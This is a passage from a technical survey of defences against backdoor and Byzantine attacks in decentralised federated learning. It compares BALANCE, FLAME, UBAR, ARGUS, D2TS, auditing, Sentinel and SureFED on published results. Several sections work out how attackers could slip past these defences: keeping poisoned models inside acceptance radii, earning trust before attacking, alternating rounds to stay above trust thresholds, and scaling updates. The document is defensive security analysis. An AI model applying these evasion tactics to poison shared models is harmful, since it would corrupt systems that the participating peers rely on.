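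The main results cover three attacks. IBA and A3FL optimise the trigger to get past filters, whereas Neurotoxin uses a fixed trigger and keeps its changes to the model small. With similar data, success rates averaged 0.57 for IBA, 0.33 for A3FL and 0.22 for Neurotoxin. With heterogeneous data, the averages rose to 0.74, 0.52 and 0.35.

The lowest values in BackDFL probably mean there is no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, no defence scores below 0.128. A tenth of the test images already belong to the attacker's class, so even a clean model scores about 0.10 if those images are counted.

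The table averages the results for eight of the defences over the three attacks and both datasets. FLAME, a defence from server-based learning, clusters the models, clips them and adds noise.

| Defence | Similar data | Heterogeneous data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALANCE with an adaptive radius | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| FLAME | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| UBAR | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| DFL-Dual | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
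| Trimmed mean | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| BALANCE | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Clipping | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Bouchiha and colleagues call adaptive BALANCE and FLAME the most consistent defences, with averages of 0.347 and 0.341. But their individual results for FLAME average 0.362, which puts it just behind adaptive BALANCE. UBAR comes close to both but rejects many honest neighbours. On the traffic signs with heterogeneous data, the least accurate peer reached only 80 to 83 per cent accuracy with UBAR, compared with near or above 90 per cent with most other defences.

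Multi-Krum and DFL-Dual perform best in the table when data are similar and lose the most when data differ. Both work by finding models that resemble one another, so they depend heavily on the first premise.

Clipping is the weakest of the 13 defences, at 0.685. The rule seems to limit each model's norm, as in the BALANCE paper, so the result may not apply to ClippedGossip.

Some defences did worse than plain averaging, which has no defence. On the traffic signs with heterogeneous data, the A3FL attack had a success rate of 0.58 under plain averaging, 0.80 under DFL-Dual, 0.85 under Multi-Krum and 0.90 under clipping. This is probably because 17 of the 20 peers are honest and their models dilute the backdoor, so a rule that discards or shrinks honest models along with malicious ones weakens this dilution.

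### Photographs and traffic signs

IBA defeated every defence on CIFAR-10. Its success rate was at least 0.68 in all 26 combinations of defence and data split, and at least 0.90 against adaptive BALANCE. On the traffic signs with similar data, six defences, including adaptive BALANCE, UBAR, Multi-Krum and FLAME, kept the attack's success rate to 0.10 or less. With heterogeneous data, only adaptive BALANCE (0.37), UBAR (0.40) and the server defence SPP (0.40) kept it below 0.50.

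Bouchiha and colleagues attribute the contrast to CIFAR-10, where models separate the classes by smaller margins, so less manipulation is needed to change a model's answer. But the two groups of peers also train different networks. The CIFAR-10 peers train ResNet-18, a deep network with about 11 million parameters, while the traffic-sign peers train a much shallower one. Either the images or the network could make a backdoor easier to hide.

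### A radius that follows the neighbours

The adaptive version of BALANCE no longer ties the acceptance radius to the norm of the peer's own model. In each round t, the peer takes the median of its distances to the received models. It also computes the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of how far those distances lie from their own median. The radius is then

r(t) = min( median + MAD, r(t − 1) ) / ( 1 + c · MAD · λ(t) )

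where c is a constant and λ(t) grows with the round number, as in BALANCE.

In the six-model example, the five distances from O are 1, 1, 2.83, 2.83 and 5. The median is 2.83 and the MAD is 1.83. The first round has no earlier radius, and if λ starts at 0, the new radius is 4.66. The peer accepts A, B and both copies of M but rejects the honest D, just as under the original rule. However, adding a parameter with value 100 to every model would no longer make the peer accept everything, because it wouldn't change the distances.

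The MAD also lets the rule accept more neighbours than the median-based variant that Fang and colleagues tried. With ten neighbours at distances 1, 2, …, 10, the adaptive rule starts with a radius of 5.5 + 2.5 = 8 and accepts eight neighbours instead of at most five.

The radius can never grow under the formula, so peers may still reject honest neighbours late in training, as under the original rule. Attackers who make up most of a peer's neighbours can also set the median.

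The good results also depend on the training settings. Against A3FL on the traffic signs, adaptive BALANCE held the attack's success rate to 0.07 when peers trained on batches of 32 images. With batches of 16, the rate was 0.58, hardly better than the 0.61 under plain averaging. In a separate test with more attackers, adaptive BALANCE, FLAME and Multi-Krum did well when up to a quarter of peers were malicious, but on the traffic signs they did much worse when more than a third were.

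### When the reference absorbs the backdoor

Rules that measure distance from a peer's own model rely on that model being clean. Bouchiha and colleagues identify this as one of two reasons why defences that work on a server fail without one. The other is that each peer sees only a few models. Once a peer has absorbed part of a backdoor, later models with the same backdoor look close to its own.

Suppose that all honest models start at the same point and have norm 10. Each honest peer has ten neighbours, one of them malicious, and the malicious neighbour always sends a model that lies 3 away in the direction of the backdoor. This is exactly BALANCE's starting radius, so the peers accept it. If they have all moved a distance x towards the backdoor, then with α = 0.5 the next round takes them to

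0.5x + 0.5 · (0.9x + 0.1 · 3) = 0.95x + 0.15

The gap to the malicious model therefore shrinks by 5 per cent per round. If training lasts 100 rounds, BALANCE's radius shrinks by only 1 per cent per round, so it stays larger than the gap. After 30 rounds the malicious model is 0.64 away and the radius is 2.22, so the peers accept the model. They reject an honest newcomer whose model is still at the starting point, because it is 2.36 away.

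The example leaves out honest training, which would remove some of the backdoor. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, found that this helps little. They trained 16 peers, one of them malicious, on CIFAR-10, with three neighbours each. With no defence, the backdoor's success rate averaged about 60 per cent across honest peers and exceeded 80 per cent at the attacker's neighbours. When the attacker stopped at round 100, the average fell by only 30 percentage points in 80 rounds, and it rebounded quickly once the attack resumed.

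A filter that catches most poisoned models isn't enough to stop the attack. When honest peers rejected half of the attacker's models, the average success rate was still 55 per cent, and when they rejected three quarters, it was 34 per cent.

Bouchiha and colleagues also tested SPP against Neurotoxin on smartphone motion data, with and without a server. The attack's success rate was roughly 0.16 to 0.21 with a server, about what a clean model would score with six classes, but close to 1 without one.

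### The shape of the graph

Bouchiha and colleagues also ran the Neurotoxin attack on the motion data in six different networks, from round 25 to round 50. Without a defence, the highest success rate at any honest peer ranged from 65 per cent in a network of 50 peers with ten neighbours each to 98 per cent on a ring. Each peer on a ring has only two neighbours, so a single attacker makes up half of them and its influence is diluted little.

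Only adaptive BALANCE and UBAR suppressed the backdoor on all six graphs. Both brought its success rate below 50 per cent within six rounds and to 21 per cent or less by the end. The trimmed mean suppressed the backdoor immediately on five graphs but failed on a small-world network, in which a few long links connect distant peers.

With BALANCE and DFL-Dual, by contrast, the backdoor persisted through the remaining 50 or so rounds on four graphs with many short paths between peers, but faded on the ring. Short paths carry a backdoor to many peers quickly, which leaves fewer clean models to dilute it. They can also speed up recovery, but only if the defence keeps out new poisoned models.

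This test was easy because it used a small model and the weakest of the three attacks, so a rule that fails it is unlikely to work against IBA.

### Why BALANCE did better in its own paper

In the tests by Fang and colleagues, the success rate of a backdoor under BALANCE was 0.01 or 0.02 on every real dataset. In BackDFL's main experiment, the rate was between 0.46 and 0.86 in 11 of 12 cases. The share of attackers doesn't explain the difference, because it was higher in the earlier tests (20 per cent) than in BackDFL (15 per cent).

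The attack itself probably matters most. In the earlier tests, malicious peers multiplied their backdoored models by the total number of peers before sending them. If a peer multiplies its whole model by 20, the distance from an honest model is about 19 times the model's norm, more than 60 times BALANCE's starting radius. Any reasonable distance test would reject it. BackDFL also includes a scaled-up attack, but Bouchiha and colleagues left it out of the main results because it was generally less effective than the subtler ones.

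Honest models were also much closer together in the earlier tests. In those tests, peers started from the same model by default and trained on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.0003, compared with 0.01 in BackDFL. The BackDFL paper doesn't give the acceptance factor it used for BALANCE, but it was probably well above the original 0.3. At 0.3, peers with unrelated starting models reject one another, so no backdoor could have spread.

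Part of the gap comes from differences in measurement. Fang and colleagues tested the final models, whereas BackDFL's main figures show the highest rate that any honest peer reached. Those figures also seem to include images that already belong to the attacker's class.

The two studies' results agree more closely on the datasets they share. In BackDFL's tests with short attacks, BALANCE brought the attack's final success rate below 0.22 on MNIST and to 0.20 or less on the motion data, although it then failed on the motion data in four of the six graphs. The original result therefore seems sound for crude backdoors and small models that stay close together, but it is little evidence of how BALANCE performs against an attacker who tries to keep the backdoored model within the radius.

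### Asking the sender's other neighbours

ARGUS, the defence that Biswas and colleagues proposed in May 2026, examines a received model's behaviour instead of its distance. It also uses the fact that several peers in peer-to-peer learning receive the same model and can compare their findings, which most defences treat as a disadvantage.

1. For each possible answer, the peer searches for a small patch that makes the received model give that answer when added to the peer's own images. It uses at most one image per class.
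2. If the best patch works on more than half of the images, the peer flags the model and asks the sender's other neighbours what patch they found.
3. It rejects the model if enough of them found a similar patch.

Searching for triggers produces too many false alarms on its own. A model trained mostly on one class is biased towards it, so almost any patch can make the model predict that class. With very heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, a version of ARGUS without the cross-check rejected 82 per cent of all models, and accuracy fell 13 points below that of a perfect detector. False patches look like scattered noise and differ from peer to peer because they depend on the searching peer's own images. A real trigger is part of the model, so different peers tend to find it in the same place. Cross-checking the patches between peers cut rejections to 14 per cent, about as many as a perfect detector makes.

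The rule counts two patches as similar if their structural similarity, a standard image measure that equals 1 for identical images, is above a threshold. Biswas and colleagues set this threshold before training, without any data. They generated 10,000 pairs of smooth random patterns, kept the strongest 5 per cent of pixels in each, and chose the similarity that only 1 per cent of pairs exceeded. For CIFAR-10 the threshold is 0.42, compared with an average similarity of about 0.20 for the random pairs. It depends on image size, and is 0.15 for the larger images of Tiny ImageNet.

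Setting the threshold moderately too high does little harm. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.57 raised the attack's success rate only from 2.9 to 5.7 per cent, but a threshold of 0.72 raised it to 48 per cent. A threshold of 0.27 lowered accuracy from 54 to 44 per cent because the peers rejected too many honest models.

The main experiments had 16 peers with three neighbours each, two of them malicious. The table gives the average success rate among honest peers, followed by their average accuracy, both as percentages. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters from many writers.

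| Defence | CIFAR-10, very heterogeneous | CIFAR-10, less heterogeneous | FEMNIST | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 / 35 | 72 / 43 | 100 / 69 | 47 / 28 |
| Clipping with two limits | 29 / 31 | 25 / 38 | 58 / 68 | 9 / 20 |
| Multi-Krum | 18 / 42 | 15 / 47 | 0 / 73 | 0 / 37 |
| ARGUS | 7 / 46 | 2 / 53 | 0 / 73 | 0 / 43 |
| Perfect detector | 0 / 48 | 0 / 55 | 0 / 74 | 0 / 48 |

The two-limit clipping of Syros and colleagues stopped the backdoor completely in their own tests but only reduced it here. Multi-Krum did much better here than in BackDFL. The attackers in these experiments ignored the models they received, so that honest models wouldn't weaken the backdoor. Their own models therefore drifted away from the rest, which makes them easy to find by distance. An attacker who mixed in some honest models would be harder for Multi-Krum to detect.

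ARGUS doesn't use the peer's own model as a reference, so a peer that has absorbed part of a backdoor can still find the trigger in what it receives. A peer suspends a sender after two confirmed rejections in a row and permanently excludes it after one more within three rounds. This can also affect honest peers that have picked up the backdoor, which Biswas and colleagues accept because such peers would keep spreading it for many rounds.

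The cross-check depends on a new form of the second premise, because it needs honest peers to confirm each other's findings. If one confirmation is enough to reject a peer, every peer must have at least two honest neighbours. On a ring with two adjacent malicious peers, each malicious peer had only one honest neighbour, and no one could confirm what that neighbour found. The attack's success rate at those two honest neighbours was 48.5 per cent, compared with an average of 5.7 per cent at the others.

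Requiring more confirmations makes it harder for colluders to frame an honest peer, but also harder to detect a malicious one. In a fully linked network of eight peers, four of them malicious, a rule requiring three confirmations caught only 16 per cent of the malicious models, and the backdoor succeeded 26 per cent of the time. The main experiments required just one confirmation. The attackers in those experiments tried to frame honest peers, but with random patches, which rarely match anything.

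Biswas and colleagues also considered attackers who try to make the witnesses disagree. An attacker could send each neighbour a model with a different trigger, but peers could expose this by comparing short digital fingerprints of the models they received. The attacker could also move the trigger from round to round. Without a defence, this lowered the backdoor's success rate from 79 to 50 per cent, and with ARGUS the rate was still only 1.7 per cent.

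The search is slow because the peer repeats it for every neighbour and every class. Rounds took 3.7 times as long on FEMNIST and 9 times as long on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, while the extra communication was negligible.

ARGUS also looks only for small patches. It doesn't cover backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the scene, such as cars of a certain colour, because no added patch reproduces such a feature. Biswas and colleagues didn't test it against IBA or A3FL, whose optimised triggers did the most damage in BackDFL.

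## Adding past behaviour and tests on a peer's own data

A distance test uses only model parameters, usually just those from the latest round. A peer can gather more evidence without a server by recording how each neighbour behaved in earlier rounds and using its own data to test the neighbour's model. The record might expose an attacker whose individual updates look harmless, and the test might expose a model that is close to the peer's own but makes more mistakes than it should. Both methods also create new weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

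### D2TS: a score with a memory

Dual-domain trust scoring (D2TS) comes from *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026). It is part of DFL-C, a system for groups, such as robot swarms, in which every peer needs to hold the same model. In each round, every peer trains the shared model and sends its update to all the others. D2TS measures each update in two ways.

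- **Closeness.** C = exp(−K/c₁), where K is the sum of squared distances to the nearest other updates, as in Multi-Krum.
- **Stability.** T = exp(−V/c₂), where V is the average squared change in the sender's update from one round to the next over a window of recent rounds.

The constants c₁ and c₂ set how quickly the two values fall. The score for the round is q = √(C · T), and the trust score is a moving average:

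new score = 0.8 · old score + 0.2 · q / (sum of q over all accepted updates)

The new score is the update's weight in the shared model. If an update arrives too late, the peer's score shrinks by a fifth, so a slow but honest peer loses trust gradually and can regain it.

D2TS is far harsher on a peer that sends different updates to different peers, giving it a score of zero for a set number of rounds. To detect this, the peers forward what they receive to one another, and an update counts only if enough of them report the same version. With ten peers, three of them Byzantine, an update needs seven matching reports. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, so for two versions to count, at least one honest peer would have to report both, which honest peers don't do. This blocks attacks that depend on sending different updates to different peers, such as dissensus and the sandtrap.

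DFL-C requires every peer to hear from every other, and fewer than a third of all peers may be Byzantine. It therefore gives up the sparse graphs that limit communication in peer-to-peer learning. Agreeing on the updates took tens of milliseconds for a small image classifier and seconds to tens of seconds for larger networks. Li and colleagues call this time minimal compared with training. That is true on their Raspberry Pi computers, where a round took one to four hours, but on their GPU machines a training session took only 3 to 10 seconds. They tested at most 13 peers.

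One set of experiments compared DFL-C with BALANCE in networks of ten peers, using clothing images and attackers who trained on false labels. When data was very heterogeneous across peers, DFL-C reached 68 per cent accuracy, while BALANCE averaged 55 per cent and its worst peer reached 35 per cent. Without attackers, DFL-C reached 69 per cent and BALANCE averaged 63 per cent, so part of the gap was unrelated to defence. Each BALANCE peer received updates from only five neighbours, while each DFL-C peer received them from the whole network. Both methods kept a simple backdoor's success rate near zero.

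### Attackers who first build trust

In the backdoor test, the attackers began in the first round, before they had built any reputation. A patient attacker would behave well first. Suppose its score reaches 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, before it turns malicious, and it gets a zero for every round after that. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest round, its score falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, so it takes four rounds to drop below one half. If the score is also the mixing weight, the weights from the first attack onwards add up to 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4, so the attacker gets the equivalent of four rounds at full weight even though the peers recognise every attack.

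In D2TS the scores are shares of the total, so ten equally trusted peers have 0.1 each. However bad an update is, its sender keeps at least four fifths of its old score in that round, which is 0.08 here. As with plain averaging, an attacker can therefore move the shared model by any vector v, in this case by sending 12.5v, because the formulas do not limit an update's length. Since all honest peers hold the same model, the attack would affect all of them at once. A scoring rule without memory would have given such a distant update almost no weight.

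The stability measure is also slow to react to a sudden change of behaviour. As printed, its formula compares only updates from earlier rounds, so the change affects it a round late.

The stability score can even reward a steady attacker. Honest updates vary from round to round because each peer trains on random batches, whereas an attacker can push in the same direction every time, which also does the most damage. In the earlier example, honest models lie at distance D from their average, in random directions, and colluders lie at D/2, all on one side. Suppose the updates of seven honest peers and three colluders follow this pattern, with constants chosen so that an honest update gets 0.37 for both closeness and stability. If the honest average hardly changes between rounds, the colluders get 0.62 for closeness and 1 for stability. Their combined weight then tends towards 48 per cent, compared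 with 30 per cent under plain averaging.

Li and colleagues leave the stability of their scores under adaptive attack to future work. They also warn that an honest peer whose data change abruptly may temporarily lose trust.

### Probing models with secret inputs

*Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026) also uses a moving average, but it tracks a model's behaviour instead of its position in parameter space. Some peers act as auditors and run three checks on the models they receive.

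- They feed the model meaningless inputs, such as random noise or a checkerboard. A clean model should be unsure what it sees, while a backdoored one may lean confidently towards the attacker's class.
- They add small random disturbances inside the network and measure how much its predictions change. An attacker who trains a model to look unsure about noise may leave it with abrupt boundaries between answers, which this check is meant to reveal.
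- They run 16 clean examples through the model and look for a few neurons with extreme activity, which a hidden trigger may need.

The auditor measures how far each result lies from the median of the audited neighbours, in units of the median absolute deviation (MAD). The three deviations give a reward of exp(−(Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃)) for the round, and the trust score is a moving average of these rewards. The score starts at 0.5, and the auditor uses only neighbours whose score is above 0.4. It occasionally audits neglected neighbours again so that it can correct early mistakes.

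Auditing takes time, so only 4 well-connected peers out of the 20 did it. After weighting their own model, the other peers gave most of the remaining weight to neighbouring auditors. The attackers adjusted their models to pass tests of distance and direction. On traffic signs, with 30 per cent of peers malicious, the backdoor succeeded under plain averaging 60 per cent of the time in a network with a few hubs and 73 per cent in one where all peers had the same number of links. Auditing cut these rates to 4 and 5 per cent and kept accuracy at about 85 per cent. FLAME, the clustering defence, held the backdoor to 10 and 14 per cent, but its accuracy was only about 73 per cent.

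On medical text, auditing left attack success rates of 10 and 19 per cent. When the researchers placed the auditors at random instead, the rates were 29 and 27 per cent, so a good part of the result depends on where the auditors are placed.

By the definition of the MAD, at least half of the audited neighbours have a deviation of 1 or more on any check, even if all are honest. Under the printed scoring rule, a neighbour with a deviation of 1 on all three checks earns a reward of only 0.05. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest round, its score would fall from 0.5 to 0.41 and then to 0.34, and the auditor would reject it from the second round on. Pan and Tang don't report the weight they used, so it is unclear how their auditors avoided rejecting most honest neighbours.

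With a fixed threshold, an attacker can also work out how often it can misbehave. Suppose that good rounds earn 1, bad rounds earn 0, and the newest round again has a weight of 0.2. If an attacker alternates good and bad rounds, its score swings between 0.56 and 0.44 and never falls to the threshold, so the auditor accepts every malicious model. This is more than enough to do harm, because the backdoor that Biswas and colleagues tested survived even when honest peers rejected half of the attacker's models. A rule could make trust fall much faster than it rises, as D2TS does for split messages, but honest peers would then also lose more trust after a single bad round.

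Keeping the inputs secret offers some protection, because an attacker can't train its model to pass a check it can't predict. In the image experiments, however, only the noise was random. The checkerboard and a colour shift were fixed, so an attacker could learn about them. The auditors also needed an honest majority among their neighbours, since the median would otherwise reflect the attackers. Pan and Tang accept that beyond some level of heterogeneity their checks can't distinguish unusual honest models from malicious ones.

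### One examination and a permanent ban

In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) try to identify the Byzantine peers once and ignore them permanently. If this succeeds, the honest peers can return to ordinary averaging and train without the lasting error that BALANCE and ClippedGossip introduce.

The peers first train for a while with an existing rule such as UBAR, BALANCE or IOS. Then comes the examination.

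1. Each peer splits a reserved set of its data into two random halves, computes a gradient on each half, and sends both gradients to its neighbours.
2. The receiving peer estimates the typical gradient g from all the first halves, using an average that resists outliers.
3. It scores each neighbour by the dot product of (first gradient − g) and (second gradient − g), in the simplest version.
4. It cuts off neighbours whose scores exceed a threshold.

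For an honest neighbour, the two differences are mostly independent noise, so the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. A neighbour with different data deviates in the same direction both times, so its score is large and positive.

Honest scores are symmetric around zero, so a peer can use the negative scores to choose a threshold. Suppose ten neighbours score −2, −1, −1, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 9, 10 and 12. A threshold of 1.5 would cut off four neighbours. One score is at −1.5 or below, so about one of those four is probably honest. That is 25 per cent, above the researchers' target of 20 per cent. With a threshold just above 2, no score is equally far below zero, so the peer cuts off the top three.

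The test used MNIST and 150 peers, each linked to about half of the others, and 20 per cent of the peers were Byzantine. Every honest peer identified all its Byzantine neighbours, and accuracy was about 97 per cent under all three attacks. When BALANCE ran throughout training instead, accuracy was 97 per cent under two of the attacks but only 87 per cent under the third, in which Byzantine peers trained on very noisy images.

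The peers also cut off honest neighbours. Zhang and colleagues write that these made up less than 20 per cent of all removals, but their results show up to 40 per cent. At that rate, a peer with about 75 neighbours, 15 of them Byzantine, loses some 10 of its 60 honest ones. A dense network can tolerate this, but a sparse one may not. Even with no attackers, a peer cuts off an honest neighbour whenever the score farthest from zero is positive, which happens about half the time. One theorem limits the number of such mistakes to 2(log m)³ in a large network of m peers, but for m = 150 this is about 250, more than the number of peers.

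Missing an attacker is worse, because nothing restrains it afterwards. In one setting with 10 per cent Byzantine peers, 99.7 per cent of honest peers found all their Byzantine neighbours, yet accuracy averaged 79 per cent over five runs. That average would fit four normal runs and one that failed completely.

The same gap makes this method the easiest for a patient attacker to beat. The attacker has to send honest gradients only once, at the examination, and can then attack plain averaging for the rest of training. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether repeated examinations could handle peers that change their behaviour. They also assume that all honest peers' data come from one distribution. If the distributions differed, an honest peer would deviate in the same direction on both halves and look exactly like an attacker.

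### Testing a model on local data

In UBAR's second stage, a peer tests the models that survived the ranking by distance on a random batch of its own training data. It keeps those whose loss, the error measure that training tries to reduce, is no higher than its own model's.

Testing received models on a peer's own data can catch a model that is close to the peer's own but inaccurate, however many colluders agree with one another. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where all peers had similar data, UBAR on its own kept accuracy at about 93 per cent under all three attacks, while plain averaging fell to between 10 and 65 per cent. The test adds computing time, but UBAR as a whole was much faster than Krum in the timings by Guo and colleagues.

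A peer's local data may not be representative. Suppose 95 per cent of a peer's images show the digit 3. Its model recognises 99 per cent of 3s and 50 per cent of other digits, while a neighbour's model recognises 95 per cent of 3s and 90 per cent of other digits.

| Model | Accuracy on the peer's data | Accuracy on all ten digits equally |
|---|---|---|
| The peer's own | 96.6% | 54.9% |
| The neighbour's | 94.8% | 90.5% |

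If losses rank the models in the same order as accuracy, the peer rejects a model that is far better at the full task. UBAR makes this more likely because it tests models on the data the peer's own model was trained on.

A peer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and trust a harmful model. If it has no images of 7, its tests can't show that a model labels every 7 as a 1. This attack needs only a gap in the victim's data, not a trigger. A backdoor is the extreme case, because no honest peer has the trigger in its data.

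Error rates measured on small samples are noisy. If a model's true error rate is 10 per cent, the rate measured on 300 random images typically differs from it by about 1.7 percentage points. If an attacker raises the error by less than that in each round, the increase is hard to distinguish from chance variation.

### Sentinel

Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023), in *Sentinel*, combine a distance, a test and a length limit.

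1. The peer computes the cosine similarity between its own model and the neighbour's for each layer, averages the results, and discards models below a threshold.
2. It computes the loss of each remaining model on about 300 or more examples that it kept out of training, and averages this with the same neighbour's earlier losses. Models that do no worse than its own get a weight of 1, and the weight of the others falls as their loss rises.
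3. It shrinks any layer that is longer than the corresponding layer of its own model, which limits attackers who scale their models up.

If the peer's own average loss is L and a neighbour's is higher by d, the neighbour's weight is

exp(−d/L)

and the peer sets very small weights to zero. With L = 0.5, a neighbour whose loss is 0.1 higher gets a weight of 0.82. When the peer's own loss has fallen to 0.1, the same gap gives only 0.37. The test therefore becomes stricter as the peer learns and stays lenient if it is learning nothing.

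Testing on held-out data is fairer than testing on training data, as UBAR does. The computation grows with the number of neighbours that pass the cosine filter, because the peer must run each of their models on all the test examples, but it requires no extra training.

Sentinel averages over all earlier rounds, so it has a longer memory than D2TS, and an attacker can exploit this more the longer it waits. Suppose the peer's own loss stays at 0.5, and the attacker's has been the same until it sends a ruined model with a loss of 5. Without memory, the ruined model would get a weight of about 0.0001. After 20 honest rounds it gets 0.65, and after 100 it gets 0.91. Models that fail the cosine filter don't affect this average, because the peer never computes their loss. The published tests lasted only ten rounds.

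In those tests, ten peers were all linked to one another. When the peers had similar data, Sentinel was the only method that kept its normal performance on every dataset with up to 80 per cent of them training on randomly relabelled data. It also stopped nearly all backdoors on four of the five datasets.

When peers held heterogeneous data, Sentinel fell behind simpler methods, even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, its F1 score was 0.45, compared with 0.60 for plain averaging and 0.64 for the trimmed mean. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Under random relabelling, Sentinel was among the worst methods. Feng and colleagues attribute this to its cosine filter, which rejects unusual models from honest peers, and its loss test, which penalises peers whose data contain minority patterns.

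### SureFED's clean local model

A peer's own model stops being a safe reference once it has absorbed part of an attack. *SureFED* (Heydaribeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by having each peer train two models. The peer exchanges and mixes its social model with its neighbours. It trains its local model only on its own data and never mixes it, so no neighbour can contaminate it.

A model trained on so little data is inaccurate, and the peer needs to know where. SureFED therefore uses Bayesian models, which store an estimate and a standard deviation for every parameter. The peer accepts a neighbour's social model only if, for every parameter k,

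|local estimate − neighbour's estimate| ≤ κ · local standard deviation

where κ sets how strict the test is. Take κ = 3 and a local estimate of 2. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the neighbour's value must lie between 1.7 and 2.3. If it is 1, because the peer has seen little relevant data, anything from −1 to 5 will do. The peer averages the models it accepts and gives more weight to the parameters their senders were surer of.

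It then applies the same test to its own social model. In the early rounds of training, it substitutes the local value for any parameter that fails. This lets a peer recover after contamination, which it can't do with a single reference model.

Training two models at least doubles the work, and sending a standard deviation with every parameter doubles the size of each message. This design lets Heydaribeni and colleagues prove that honest peers learn the correct parameters of a linear model even when other peers train on false labels and each honest peer observes only some of the relevant features. They also report that SureFED did better than the trimmed mean, clipping, FLTrust and Zeno (a defence that tests updates on clean data) against six kinds of attack on image classifiers, including one that planted a backdoor.

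Every parameter has to pass, so larger models need a larger κ. If an honest neighbour's parameters differed from the local ones by independent normal errors with the stated standard deviations, each would pass at κ = 3 about 99.7 per cent of the time, but all of 1,000 parameters would pass only about 7 per cent of the time. Raising κ to 5 would let most honest models of 100,000 parameters through, but an attacker could then move every parameter by five standard deviations in any direction.

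The allowance for missing data also makes a backdoor easier to hide. In the earlier example of the altered corner pixels, honest data contain no information about the weights that the attacker changed. The local model therefore stays as unsure of those weights as it was at the start, so the test is most lenient on them.

This kind of uncertainty accounts for a peer having little data, but the proof still assumes that one set of parameters is right for everyone. When peers' data differ, having more data can make a peer reject a neighbour it would otherwise accept. Suppose that individual observations have a standard deviation of 10 for the two earlier peers, whose best values are 0 and 10. With four examples, the first peer's estimate has a standard deviation of 5, so at κ = 3 it accepts anything within 15, including its neighbour. With 100 examples, the standard deviation is 1, so it accepts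 only values within 3 and rejects the neighbour.

### What replaces the honest majority

The methods differ in how many honest peers they need, and those that need fewer ask more of the peer's own data.

| Method | Honest peers required | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| D2TS | More than two thirds of all peers | Every peer hears from every other |
| Auditing by Pan and Tang | More than half of each auditor's neighbours | Attackers can't predict the probes |
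| Identification by Zhang and colleagues | More than half of all peers | Honest peers have similar data, and attackers don't change after the examination |
| UBAR | At least one neighbour | The peer knows the share of honest neighbours, and its data represent the task |
| Sentinel | No fixed share | The peer's data resemble its honest neighbours' data |
| SureFED | No fixed share | The peer's data are clean, and messages can travel between honest peers over time |

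Sentinel and SureFED don't need a majority of peers to be honest because they judge each model separately, as BALANCE does. This protects honest peers from harm, but it doesn't show that they still benefit from one another.

In Sentinel's tests with 80 per cent of peers malicious, only two of the ten peers were honest, and each had 6,000 MNIST images covering all ten digits. A peer with that much balanced data can learn the task well alone. Feng and colleagues compared Sentinel with other aggregation rules but not with training alone, so its high scores may show only that it rejected the attackers. Sentinel's results were much weaker with heterogeneous data, when peers have the most to learn from each other.
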